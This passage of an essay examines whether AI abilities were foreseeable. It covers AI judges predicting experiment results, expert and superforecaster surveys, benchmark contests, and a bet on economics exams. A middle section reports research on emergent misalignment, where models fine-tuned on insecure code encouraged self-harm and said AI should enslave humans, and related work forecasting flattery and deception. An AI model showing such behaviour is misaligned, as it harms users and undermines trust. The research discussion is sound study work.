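| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62σ |

The last column is R² divided by the slope, calculated from the two columns beside the names. It is not in the paper.

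The predictions of the best judge, Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation and were usually correct about whether a change would help or hurt. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a decline would have been right at most 57% of the time. All five models were right more often than that, and their accuracy rose when the team left out changes smaller than 0.25σ, many of which may have been noise.

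Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large effects. When a change had improved a score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2σ and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. This is true, but it doesn't mean that the models should have made bolder predictions. Unusually large outcomes are partly due to luck or details that nobody could see beforehand, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would underestimate the largest ones. To check calibration, we have to group the ideas by the judge's predictions, as in the last column of the table. When Opus 5.5 predicted an extra 1σ of improvement, the average gain was only 0.80σ, so its predictions were slightly too bold.

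Likewise, if someone picks the most surprising AI abilities and checks what forecasters had said about them, the forecasts will look too cautious even if the forecasters were well calibrated.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In a task about requests for free pizza, one change added a column with the username of the person who gave the pizza, where known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96σ, and the actual improvement was 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 may have inferred that a request with a named giver had probably succeeded. Kimi K3 had the same information but predicted a decline. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change meant to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

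Accuracy also depended on the task. The R² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 across tasks. A judge's accuracy in one area is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

The team ran each change only once, so some of the unexplained half is noise that no judge could have predicted. The programs were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The competitions are old and public, so the judges may have read discussions of what worked in them, which would make their scores higher than on an unfamiliar problem.

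### How much a fuller description helps

Bansal and colleagues also varied how much information the judges received. The shortest version left out the code for the proposed change, while the longest included the code, a description of the data and its first 20 rows. Leaving out the code lowered R² for the three strongest models, and adding the description and rows helped only Opus 5.5. The two weaker models did about equally well with any version. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, and only Opus 5.5's overall gain from the shortest version to the longest clearly exceeded it.

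This experiment is the most direct evidence available on how much a fuller explanation helps, and it suggests that extra detail helps mainly those who can already use it. However, even the shortest version included the full current program and its score, which is a measurement of the existing system. That is far more than Cochrane's "predict the next word". Because the experiment compares two detailed explanations, it doesn't show how much a judge would gain by moving from a short phrase like Cochrane's to a proper description.

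Wen and colleagues found that extra information can also lower a model's score. On 600 of their pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any related papers. Giving it the abstracts of related papers reduced this to 38.8%, because they biased it towards older ideas. Summaries of the full papers raised it to 53.0%.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the amount of reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest, R² also rose, from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The descriptions were the same, so the stronger models inferred more from them. A person who gives a quick estimate after hearing an explanation may similarly miss something it implies.

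### A result that researchers did not expect

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which researchers polled others before publishing a surprising AI result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans.

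Turner and colleagues write that the original team surveyed experts before publishing, and that the responses showed that the result was highly unexpected. Owain Evans, a member of that team, called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He said the team asked people to predict the result without telling them what it had found, and that people did not expect it. He also said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

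This is better evidence than recollection, because the people polled did not know the outcome. But neither description includes the number of people polled or the probabilities they assigned, so we can't tell whether they gave the result a 1% or a 20% chance. A poll about this particular result would also count someone as surprised if they had expected fine-tuning to have strange side effects, but not this one.

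Emergent misalignment is also a change in behaviour rather than ability. A model that can write a villain's speech on request can already produce such text, and the fine-tuning changed what it does when nobody asks for a villain. Forecasters who are bad at predicting such changes may still be good at predicting whether a model can do arithmetic, so the survey is weak evidence about whether abilities can be predicted.

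Evans described follow-up experiments that would have tested the experts harder. When the team used the same kind of training data without the flaws, the bad behaviour disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the training data asked for flawed code, for example for a computer security class. An expert who predicted which of these versions would produce the bad behaviour would have shown a much better understanding than one who only guessed that something would go wrong.

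### A measure found afterward

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for the training examples and for 822 ordinary user prompts. They calculated how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100.

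Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closer prompt always got the more evil answer. Before the fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

To get this figure, Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes much of the random variation between prompts, so in an idealised case, a correlation of −0.24 between single prompts would become about −0.74 between groups of 20. Li and colleagues also report the network layer with the strongest correlation, but they show that many other layers give a similar pattern.

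The more serious limitation is that the measure predicts only where the bad behaviour will appear if it appears at all. Someone who had calculated the distances before training could have ranked the prompts, but would not have known whether the average answer would score 28 or 0 for evilness, because harmless training data also lies closer to some prompts than to others. The experts in the survey had to predict whether there would be an effect, which the distances don't show.

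Distance also failed to predict what happened when Li and colleagues paraphrased a prompt or added a random token to it. They found a better measure for those cases, but they fitted it to answers from models that had already gone through the harmful training, so nobody could have calculated it beforehand.

Their work is a retrodiction, like Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of GPT-3's arithmetic. It shows that the starting model's activations contained a pattern related to the later behaviour. But to foresee the effect, someone would have had to know in early 2025 that this distance was worth calculating. A fairer test of the measure would fix the layer and the formula, apply them to training data that nobody has used yet, and publish the predictions before the fine-tuning starts.

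In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster uses the data and a description of the model to estimate the probability that the fine-tuning will noticeably increase one of these behaviours. The final test used the five strongest models and datasets that were not used to build the forecaster.

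Leading language models did poorly when simply asked to predict whether the behaviour would increase. The team scored them by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where it increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing would score 0.50, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. The models were recent, so their training data probably included descriptions of emergent misalignment, but this did not help them much to predict which data would cause it.

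The team then built its own forecaster. One language model searches the data for corrupting patterns, another rates how strongly they push towards each kind of bad behaviour, and a simple formula combines these ratings with how often each behaviour had increased in earlier experiments. The forecaster scored 0.80, and its average squared error was 0.134. The behaviour increased in 22% of the test cases, and predicting 22% every time would give an error of 0.172, so the forecaster's error was about a fifth lower. It could not have been built before the effect was discovered, because it learned from dozens of examples of the effect. The team measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model acts in conversation.

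### Doubts about the effect itself

If the result is weaker than people first thought, the experts who did not expect it were less wrong. The original effect depended heavily on the model and the questions. Turner and colleagues report that the most affected of the openly available models gave bad answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. By training models on data about bad medical advice, risky investments and extreme sports, they got bad answers up to 40% of the time, and the models were almost always coherent.

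A commenter under their post doubted that this confirms the original claim. The commenter said the original GPT-4o model misbehaved on 20% of a hand-picked set of questions but on only 5.7% of the questions the team had fixed in advance, about the same as a jailbroken model. The commenter also argued that the newer training data consists of bad advice, so it is less surprising that the models give bad advice about other things. Turner and colleagues replied that going from a wrong vitamin to murdering one's husband is a big leap, and that the dispute is about what counts as broad.

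*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this area, found similar rates of misaligned answers after training on harmless data. The rate was 5.9% for models that had learned unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% for those that had learned scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately malicious code. Some of the misalignment that researchers first attributed to malicious data may therefore be a more general effect of unusual fine-tuning.

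Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment in one model but found that related results depended on superficial features of the data. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist further corruption. But the good examples were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched the lengths, it could corrupt the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate depends on who judges the answers, where the cut-off lies and which questions are used, and that the rate can reflect a model's loss of ability rather than a change in its behaviour.

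The effect seems real, since several teams have reproduced it, but its size and breadth are uncertain. A 2025 forecast that training on flawed code would leave at least 90% of unrelated answers unharmed would have been wrong by one measure (20% of answers misaligned) and right by another (5.7%). Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first reported the effect, argue in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the field needs a science that can predict when such effects will occur.

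### How to build a fair test

A test of whether an AI ability was foreseeable should start with an explanation written before the result existed. Bansal and colleagues had such explanations, because the models described each change before anyone ran it. Wen and colleagues took their summaries from finished papers, whose writers knew which idea had performed better and may have stressed the details that mattered. For a past AI system, a tester can avoid this hindsight by giving judges documents from the time, such as the developer's paper on the previous model.

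The judges also need a list of possible outcomes that includes abilities that never appeared. A tester who knows the results should not pick these abilities by hand, because they could easily choose ones that are obviously false. One solution is to use every task from a benchmark published before the system was built. BIG-Bench would have worked well for the models of 2022, which learned some of its tasks and stayed at chance on many others. Each task also needs a pass mark, to avoid the kind of dispute that followed emergent misalignment.

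Half of the judges should see the explanation, and the other half should see only the date and the list of tasks. Without the second group, the tester can't tell whether a good score came from the explanation or from what the judges already knew. The tester should also check that the judges don't know the results. Wen and colleagues asked their experts whether they had read about the ideas, and discarded three answers from people who had read about both ideas.

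Economists can already run such tests on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt set up. Researchers post a description of a study there and collect forecasts before the results are in. An AI developer could do the same while training a new model. Outsiders could then check when the developer made its forecast, which they could not do for GPT-4.

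It is hard to find informed people who don't already know what existing AI systems can do. A tester could instead use a language model trained only on text from before those abilities were known, and ask it thousands of questions with and without the explanation.

Wen and colleagues come closest to providing evidence on this. They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training text ends in September 2021. It scored 45.0% before further training on their pairs and 53.7% after it. They suspect that it did worse than GPT-4.1 because its reasoning is weaker and its training covered less of the recent research. This makes it hard to use old models to judge whether an ability was foreseeable. If an old model gives an ability a 3% chance, the ability may have been hard to foresee, or the model may just be bad at forecasting. Testing a newer, better model trained only on old text would separate the two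 explanations.

Later knowledge could still leak into such a model. Web pages often carry an old date but contain newer edits. Developers usually use example conversations to teach a model to answer questions, and recently written examples could teach it that capable AI assistants exist. Wen and colleagues' extra training has the same problem for this purpose, because most of the 6,000 pairs came from papers published after 2021. A search tool can also bring in later information, and so can the wording of a question, since people rarely ask how likely something is unless it has become interesting.

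A tester can check for leaks by asking the model about equally famous events from before and after the cutoff date. The model should do well on the earlier events and noticeably worse on the later ones. If there is no drop, it has probably learned about the later events. The model's probabilities may also need correcting. Bansal and colleagues cite studies in which language models gave probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions and overestimated the size of effects in social science experiments.

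### A scored example

Suppose a developer has described a planned model and listed six tasks, each with a pass mark and a deadline. One group of judges sees only the tasks, and the other also sees the description. The table gives invented averages for the two groups.

| Task | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Did the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add four-digit numbers | 30% | 60% | Yes |
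| Translate a news article to a professional standard | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| Find a sign error in a long derivation | 5% | 6% | Yes |
| Recover a text from its hash | 5% | 1% | No |
| Predict next week's share prices better than the market | 10% | 5% | No |
| Write a novel that a publisher accepts | 20% | 30% | No |

For yes-or-no questions, a simpler form of the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). On the addition task, the first group scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the second scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Over all six tasks, the first group averages 0.283 and the second 0.204. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the judges did worse than that without the explanation and better with it.

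The explanation reduced the average error by 28%, but the sign error remained almost as surprising as before. That one task accounts for 72% of the second group's total error. Judging the explanation by a single task would be misleading, because it would seem useless based on the sign error alone and would seem to have made the model's abilities obvious based on the addition alone.

A real test would need far more than six tasks. If judges give each of 50 abilities a 6% chance of appearing, they should expect about three to appear. If ten do, the judges were almost certainly too sceptical.

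## Forecasts written down before the ability appeared

The closest existing substitute for such a test is a dated forecast. The students who predicted the results of Nixon's trips later misremembered their predictions, but their questionnaires still recorded the original answers. A forecasting website likewise keeps a probability entered in 2021. Forecasters have also given probabilities for abilities that still haven't arrived, so we can check whether they gave high probabilities to everything.

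However, nobody controlled what explanation these forecasters had. They already knew roughly how developers train AI systems, had seen earlier systems at work, and could read whatever they liked. We know from their answers what probability they gave once they had the explanation, but not how much the explanation had changed it. Many of the questions were also about the best result any team would achieve by a certain date, so forecasters had to predict what people would build as well as what it could do.

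### A contest to predict mathematics scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters had to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions that Steinhardt's group had released. The best system could then solve 6.9% of the problems, while the computer science students who tried a sample scored between 40% and 90%.

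| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (understanding videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters had considered even a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

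The forecasters had predicted 52% on MATH by 2025. Steinhardt had expected less progress, and wrote at the time, "I'm not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%." He thinks most of his colleagues would have given still lower figures, and recalls someone calling the dataset pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he had no written forecasts from his colleagues, so this is only his impression.

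The forecasters could have missed because they were careless or because the website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good forecasting record, said that without the limit, the MATH result would still very probably have been above his 95th percentile. He thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have covered the MMLU result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without the limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score in 2026 would be at least as high as the one reached in 2022.

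The evidence available in 2021 suggested slow progress. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material, so the paper was partly right that size alone would not be enough. The forecasters may have misjudged how soon someone would train a language model to do this more than what such a model could learn.

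A commenter under Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should at least have been less certain, because researchers had tried so few methods on MATH. The best score on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter admitted making this argument in hindsight, but anyone could have looked up the LAMBADA scores in 2021.

The size of the recorded error also depended on luck. Google published Minerva within a day of the deadline, and the best published score on MATH before that was about 7%. If the paper had come out a week later, that score would have been the official result, and the forecasters would have appeared too optimistic.

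### Better forecasts a year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that he did well this time. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had given a 41% chance of a lower score. The best MMLU score, GPT-4's 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile.

He had also written down where he expected the gains to come from, so he could check his reasoning. Most of the improvements he listed happened. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, and that the next model to set the record might have less mathematical training than Minerva. He acknowledges that two results are very few.

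By the time Steinhardt made these forecasts, Minerva could already solve half of the MATH problems. He was predicting how much an existing ability would improve, which the extrapolation studies found much easier than predicting when an ability will first appear. His success in 2022 is therefore only weak evidence that anyone in 2021 could have foreseen Minerva.

Hypermind's forecasters did badly again on MMLU, although they had an extra month. Their median forecast in the summer of 2022 was only 72.5%. Before the result came in, Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing models would already give about 74.2%. The forecasters therefore made at least one error they could have avoided with information available at the time.

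Some people had much better information than anyone outside the companies. One participant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. What anyone could have predicted in 2022 therefore depends on whether people like him are included.

### The persuasion tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in general) forecast 172 outcomes in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other areas, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

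| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students. This result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but they also gave low probabilities to the other three outcomes.

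If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures would imply about 1 in 500. The outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. But even if they were completely linked, the chance of all four could not be higher than the lowest probability in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

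### Milestones that AI researchers predicted

Forecasters in benchmark contests predict scores, whereas the organisation AI Impacts has asked researchers to predict when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, from 2016. The survey went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

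The survey covered 32 tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compiled median dates from this survey and a repeat in 2022. The next table gives some of them, along with his judgement of when AI first managed each task.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
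| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

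Levermore (2023) scored all 32 of the 2016 forecasts. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones by February 2023 and that the researchers had expected about 9. AI had advanced faster than they forecast in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. They would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon.

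The researchers were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.215 they would have scored by giving each of the 32 milestones a 31% chance, which matches the share that were reached. This comparison is slightly unfair to the researchers, because nobody knew that share in 2016 and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down made their forecasts look worse. Their ordering of the milestones did carry some information, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random.

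The slow milestones are also hard to interpret. A laboratory might have been able to build a champion Angry Birds player within a year if it had tried. Developers put far more effort into language and programming, so the pattern may partly reflect what they chose to work on.

Alexander was most impressed by the forecast for the school essay, which seemed correct to the exact year. That forecast, 2023, was the median only among researchers whom the survey asked for a date. The survey asked others for the probability within a given number of years, a wording that tends to produce later forecasts, and Grace and colleagues published a combined forecast of 2026. Levermore, grading in February 2023, didn't count the essay milestone as met.

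### The survey just before ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the researchers did much worse. They predicted that AI would win at poker in five years, although a program had beaten champions in 2019. They also gave future dates for writing simple Python programs and sorting new objects into classes, both of which AI had done in 2021.

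Including tasks that AI had already done might have confused the researchers surveyed, who could reasonably assume that a survey about the future would ask only about things that hadn't happened. Alexander checked for this confusion by looking at five milestones that ChatGPT was the first to reach. No AI had reached them when the survey closed, so the researchers had no reason to suspect a trick, but they still expected these milestones to take between four and ten years.

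Alexander suggests that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. If a task sounds moderately hard, they may say in 2016 that it is five to ten years away, and say the same in 2022. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. This habit would explain why the forecasts were good in the first survey and poor in the second. The possibility also weakens the 2016 evidence that researchers understood where the technology was going, because guessing from how hard a task sounds could have given similar results.

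Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks that the paper compares with the 2016 results, 15 had later dates than in 2016. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of wording and the wide disagreement between respondents suggest these experts are not accurate forecasters across all the questions.

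Forecasts of AI's mathematical ability changed a lot between 2016 and 2022. The median forecast for when AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, moved from 2051 to 2027. For proving new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, it moved from 2066 to 2037.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, several years of surprises have not been enough to correct this bias, at least on benchmarks.

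The panel's experts and superforecasters have been revising their views in that direction. In spring 2026, both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This is weaker evidence than a scored forecast because people can revise their views for many reasons.

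Forecasters now also try to predict the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions made that January. By early March, the forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too low.

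Another of those predictions was that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, the writer first concluded that this prediction had also failed, but found it more ambiguous on closer inspection. Even so, the researchers of 2016 had not expected publishable theorems for another fifty years.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

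Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. As of July 2021, the analysis found weak evidence that users had predicted faster progress than occurred. The Hypermind contest opened one month later, so a forecaster who learned from this record would have had reason to lower the MATH forecast, which was already far too low.

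Metaculus users have also repeatedly changed their forecast for when a "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, an AI has to pass the SAT (a college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a conversation test. According to Alexander, the forecast dropped from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3. Users then pushed it about 15 years later for no obvious reason, before moving it sharply earlier in the spring of 2022.

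*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI was 2028 by October 2022. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions still showed August 2028. People who expected weakly general AI soon after ChatGPT were too early by this standard, although the 2028 forecast may still prove right. A system has to meet every condition in the question, so one neglected task could delay the date even if AI improves rapidly at everything else.

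The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. Its supporting *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In May 2025 Lifland, one of the forecasters, revised the model after criticism. His probability of superhuman coders by 2027 fell but remained substantial.

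Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, later predicted when a similar milestone would arrive: a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Early in 2026 his median was late 2029, which suggests that he no longer expected events to keep pace with the original scenario. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median up to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon measurements. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier still. It is too early to grade the main prediction because 2027 hasn't begun, but the forecasters have already had to revise their dates both later and earlier.

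Lifland's record is a reason not to sort forecasters into optimists and sceptics. In 2021 he greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and in 2025 he had to push back a forecast that predicted progress too soon.

AI systems that do a whole job have taken longer than many people expected. The nearest example in the 2016 survey is telephone banking, which requires a system to understand a customer, follow procedures and complete a transaction. The median forecast for this was 2022, but neither Alexander nor Levermore thought AI had reached the milestone by 2023. By then, in Alexander's judgement, language models were answering factual questions better than experts, so a forecaster could have predicted that ability correctly and still been wrong about telephone banking.

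A forecast can be marked wrong only because it was early. In 2023, State of AI Report's *Predictions*, a yearly list, forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. Its writers, who grade the list after 12 months, marked this as a miss, but spending has since passed that amount. In the persuasion tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The State of AI forecast has the worse mark so far, but it was much closer to what happened.

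### Did technical knowledge help?

If the technical explanation makes abilities predictable, people who understand it well should forecast better than people who don't. The persuasion tournament is the best comparison because its experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. On the four AI outcomes, the experts assigned about two to four times as much probability to what actually happened as the superforecasters did.

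Part of this advantage may have come from knowing about a recent result. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and notes that the experts may have heard about it before they answered. An expert who knew Minerva's score had learned of the ability from a demonstration rather than working it out from the training method.

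The climate questions suggest another explanation, because the experts were more optimistic there too, and it made them less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which makes them more accurate only when progress is rapid. Four related AI outcomes are too few to distinguish this tendency from real insight.

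Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been very inaccurate for MATH, so these results don't mean that forecasters should have used it for AI.

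Members of the educated public did much worse than either group. Their accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median tournament participant, at about the 3rd percentile. That figure covers all subjects, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from knowledge of AI and how much from general forecasting skill.

Machine learning researchers also made the mistake about poker in the 2022 survey, despite their technical knowledge. Those who answered that question gave a median date of 2027. Many of them worked on other parts of the field and may never have thought about poker or language models. A person can understand how a network learns without knowing what other teams have already done with one.

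Whether researchers forecast casually or formally also seems to matter. Steinhardt got the impression from hallway conversations that experts underestimated progress more than professional forecasters did. When experts later made formal predictions, with a small reward for accuracy, they did better than the superforecasters. He suspects that effort explains some of the change, though the experts who choose to register a forecast may also be the better forecasters. A researcher's offhand remark that a model will never do something is therefore poor evidence of what they would have predicted after an hour's thought.

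### Which forecasts get scored

People retell surprising results more often than results that matched the forecast. The Hypermind contest is famous for its MATH forecasts, but few people mention the robustness benchmark, where progress was slower than predicted. A fair record has to include every question the forecasters answered.

Even a complete list of forecasts can mislead if someone scores it too early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 abilities a 50% chance of arriving within five years. After two years, three have arrived, all before the median date, and none of the other 17 can be late yet. Someone who looks only at those three would conclude that the forecaster consistently underestimates AI.

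Alexander reports that nine of the milestones in the 2022 survey came earlier than predicted and that none came on time or late. No milestone could have been late, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. His more informative figure is that eight of the nine arrived at a time when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance. With 32 milestones, one would expect about three such cases at most if the forecasts were well calibrated. ChatGPT accounted for five milestones at once, so those were not separate errors, but the researchers were still too pessimistic.

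Forecasts about benchmarks may underestimate progress more than forecasts about abilities that nobody is trying to improve. Researchers design benchmarks around tasks that current models fail, and other teams then work hard to raise the scores. Someone who asked forecasters in 2021 about 100 randomly chosen office tasks might have recorded fewer surprises, although nobody can know this without having asked.

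Scoring only resolved questions can also leave out underestimates. The tournament's forecast for the cost of training in 2030 looks far too low, but that question is still open, so it is not among the 38 the Forecasting Research Institute has scored.

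## People whose statements before and after are on record

A survey average doesn't show why people answered as they did, but someone who publishes a prediction under their own name usually gives a reason. If that reason was based on how developers build language models, we can learn what the technical explanation implies from whether the prediction came true. We learn much less if the reason was based on the history of overhyped inventions.

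### An economist's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics course. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. In a post on 9 January 2023, Caplan called the result "Even worse than I expected" (quoted in Matthew Barnett, *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*).

Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, offered to bet against Caplan. Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade it as he grades his students. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. If it earns an A on at least five, Caplan pays Barnett $500. Otherwise Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid him in advance. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam or a grade was unfair.

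Caplan argued from a base rate, writing that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold and deliver too little. He added that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He did not mention how developers train a language model. A reader objected that a forecaster who always applies this rule will be right 95% of the time but will miss every important technology until it is obvious.

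Two months later, GPT-4 scored 73 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If that even mix means each exam is a fair coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five As in six is 7/64, or 11%. After GPT-4's result, Caplan didn't concede, but he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," and put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which leaves Barnett with 85–90%.

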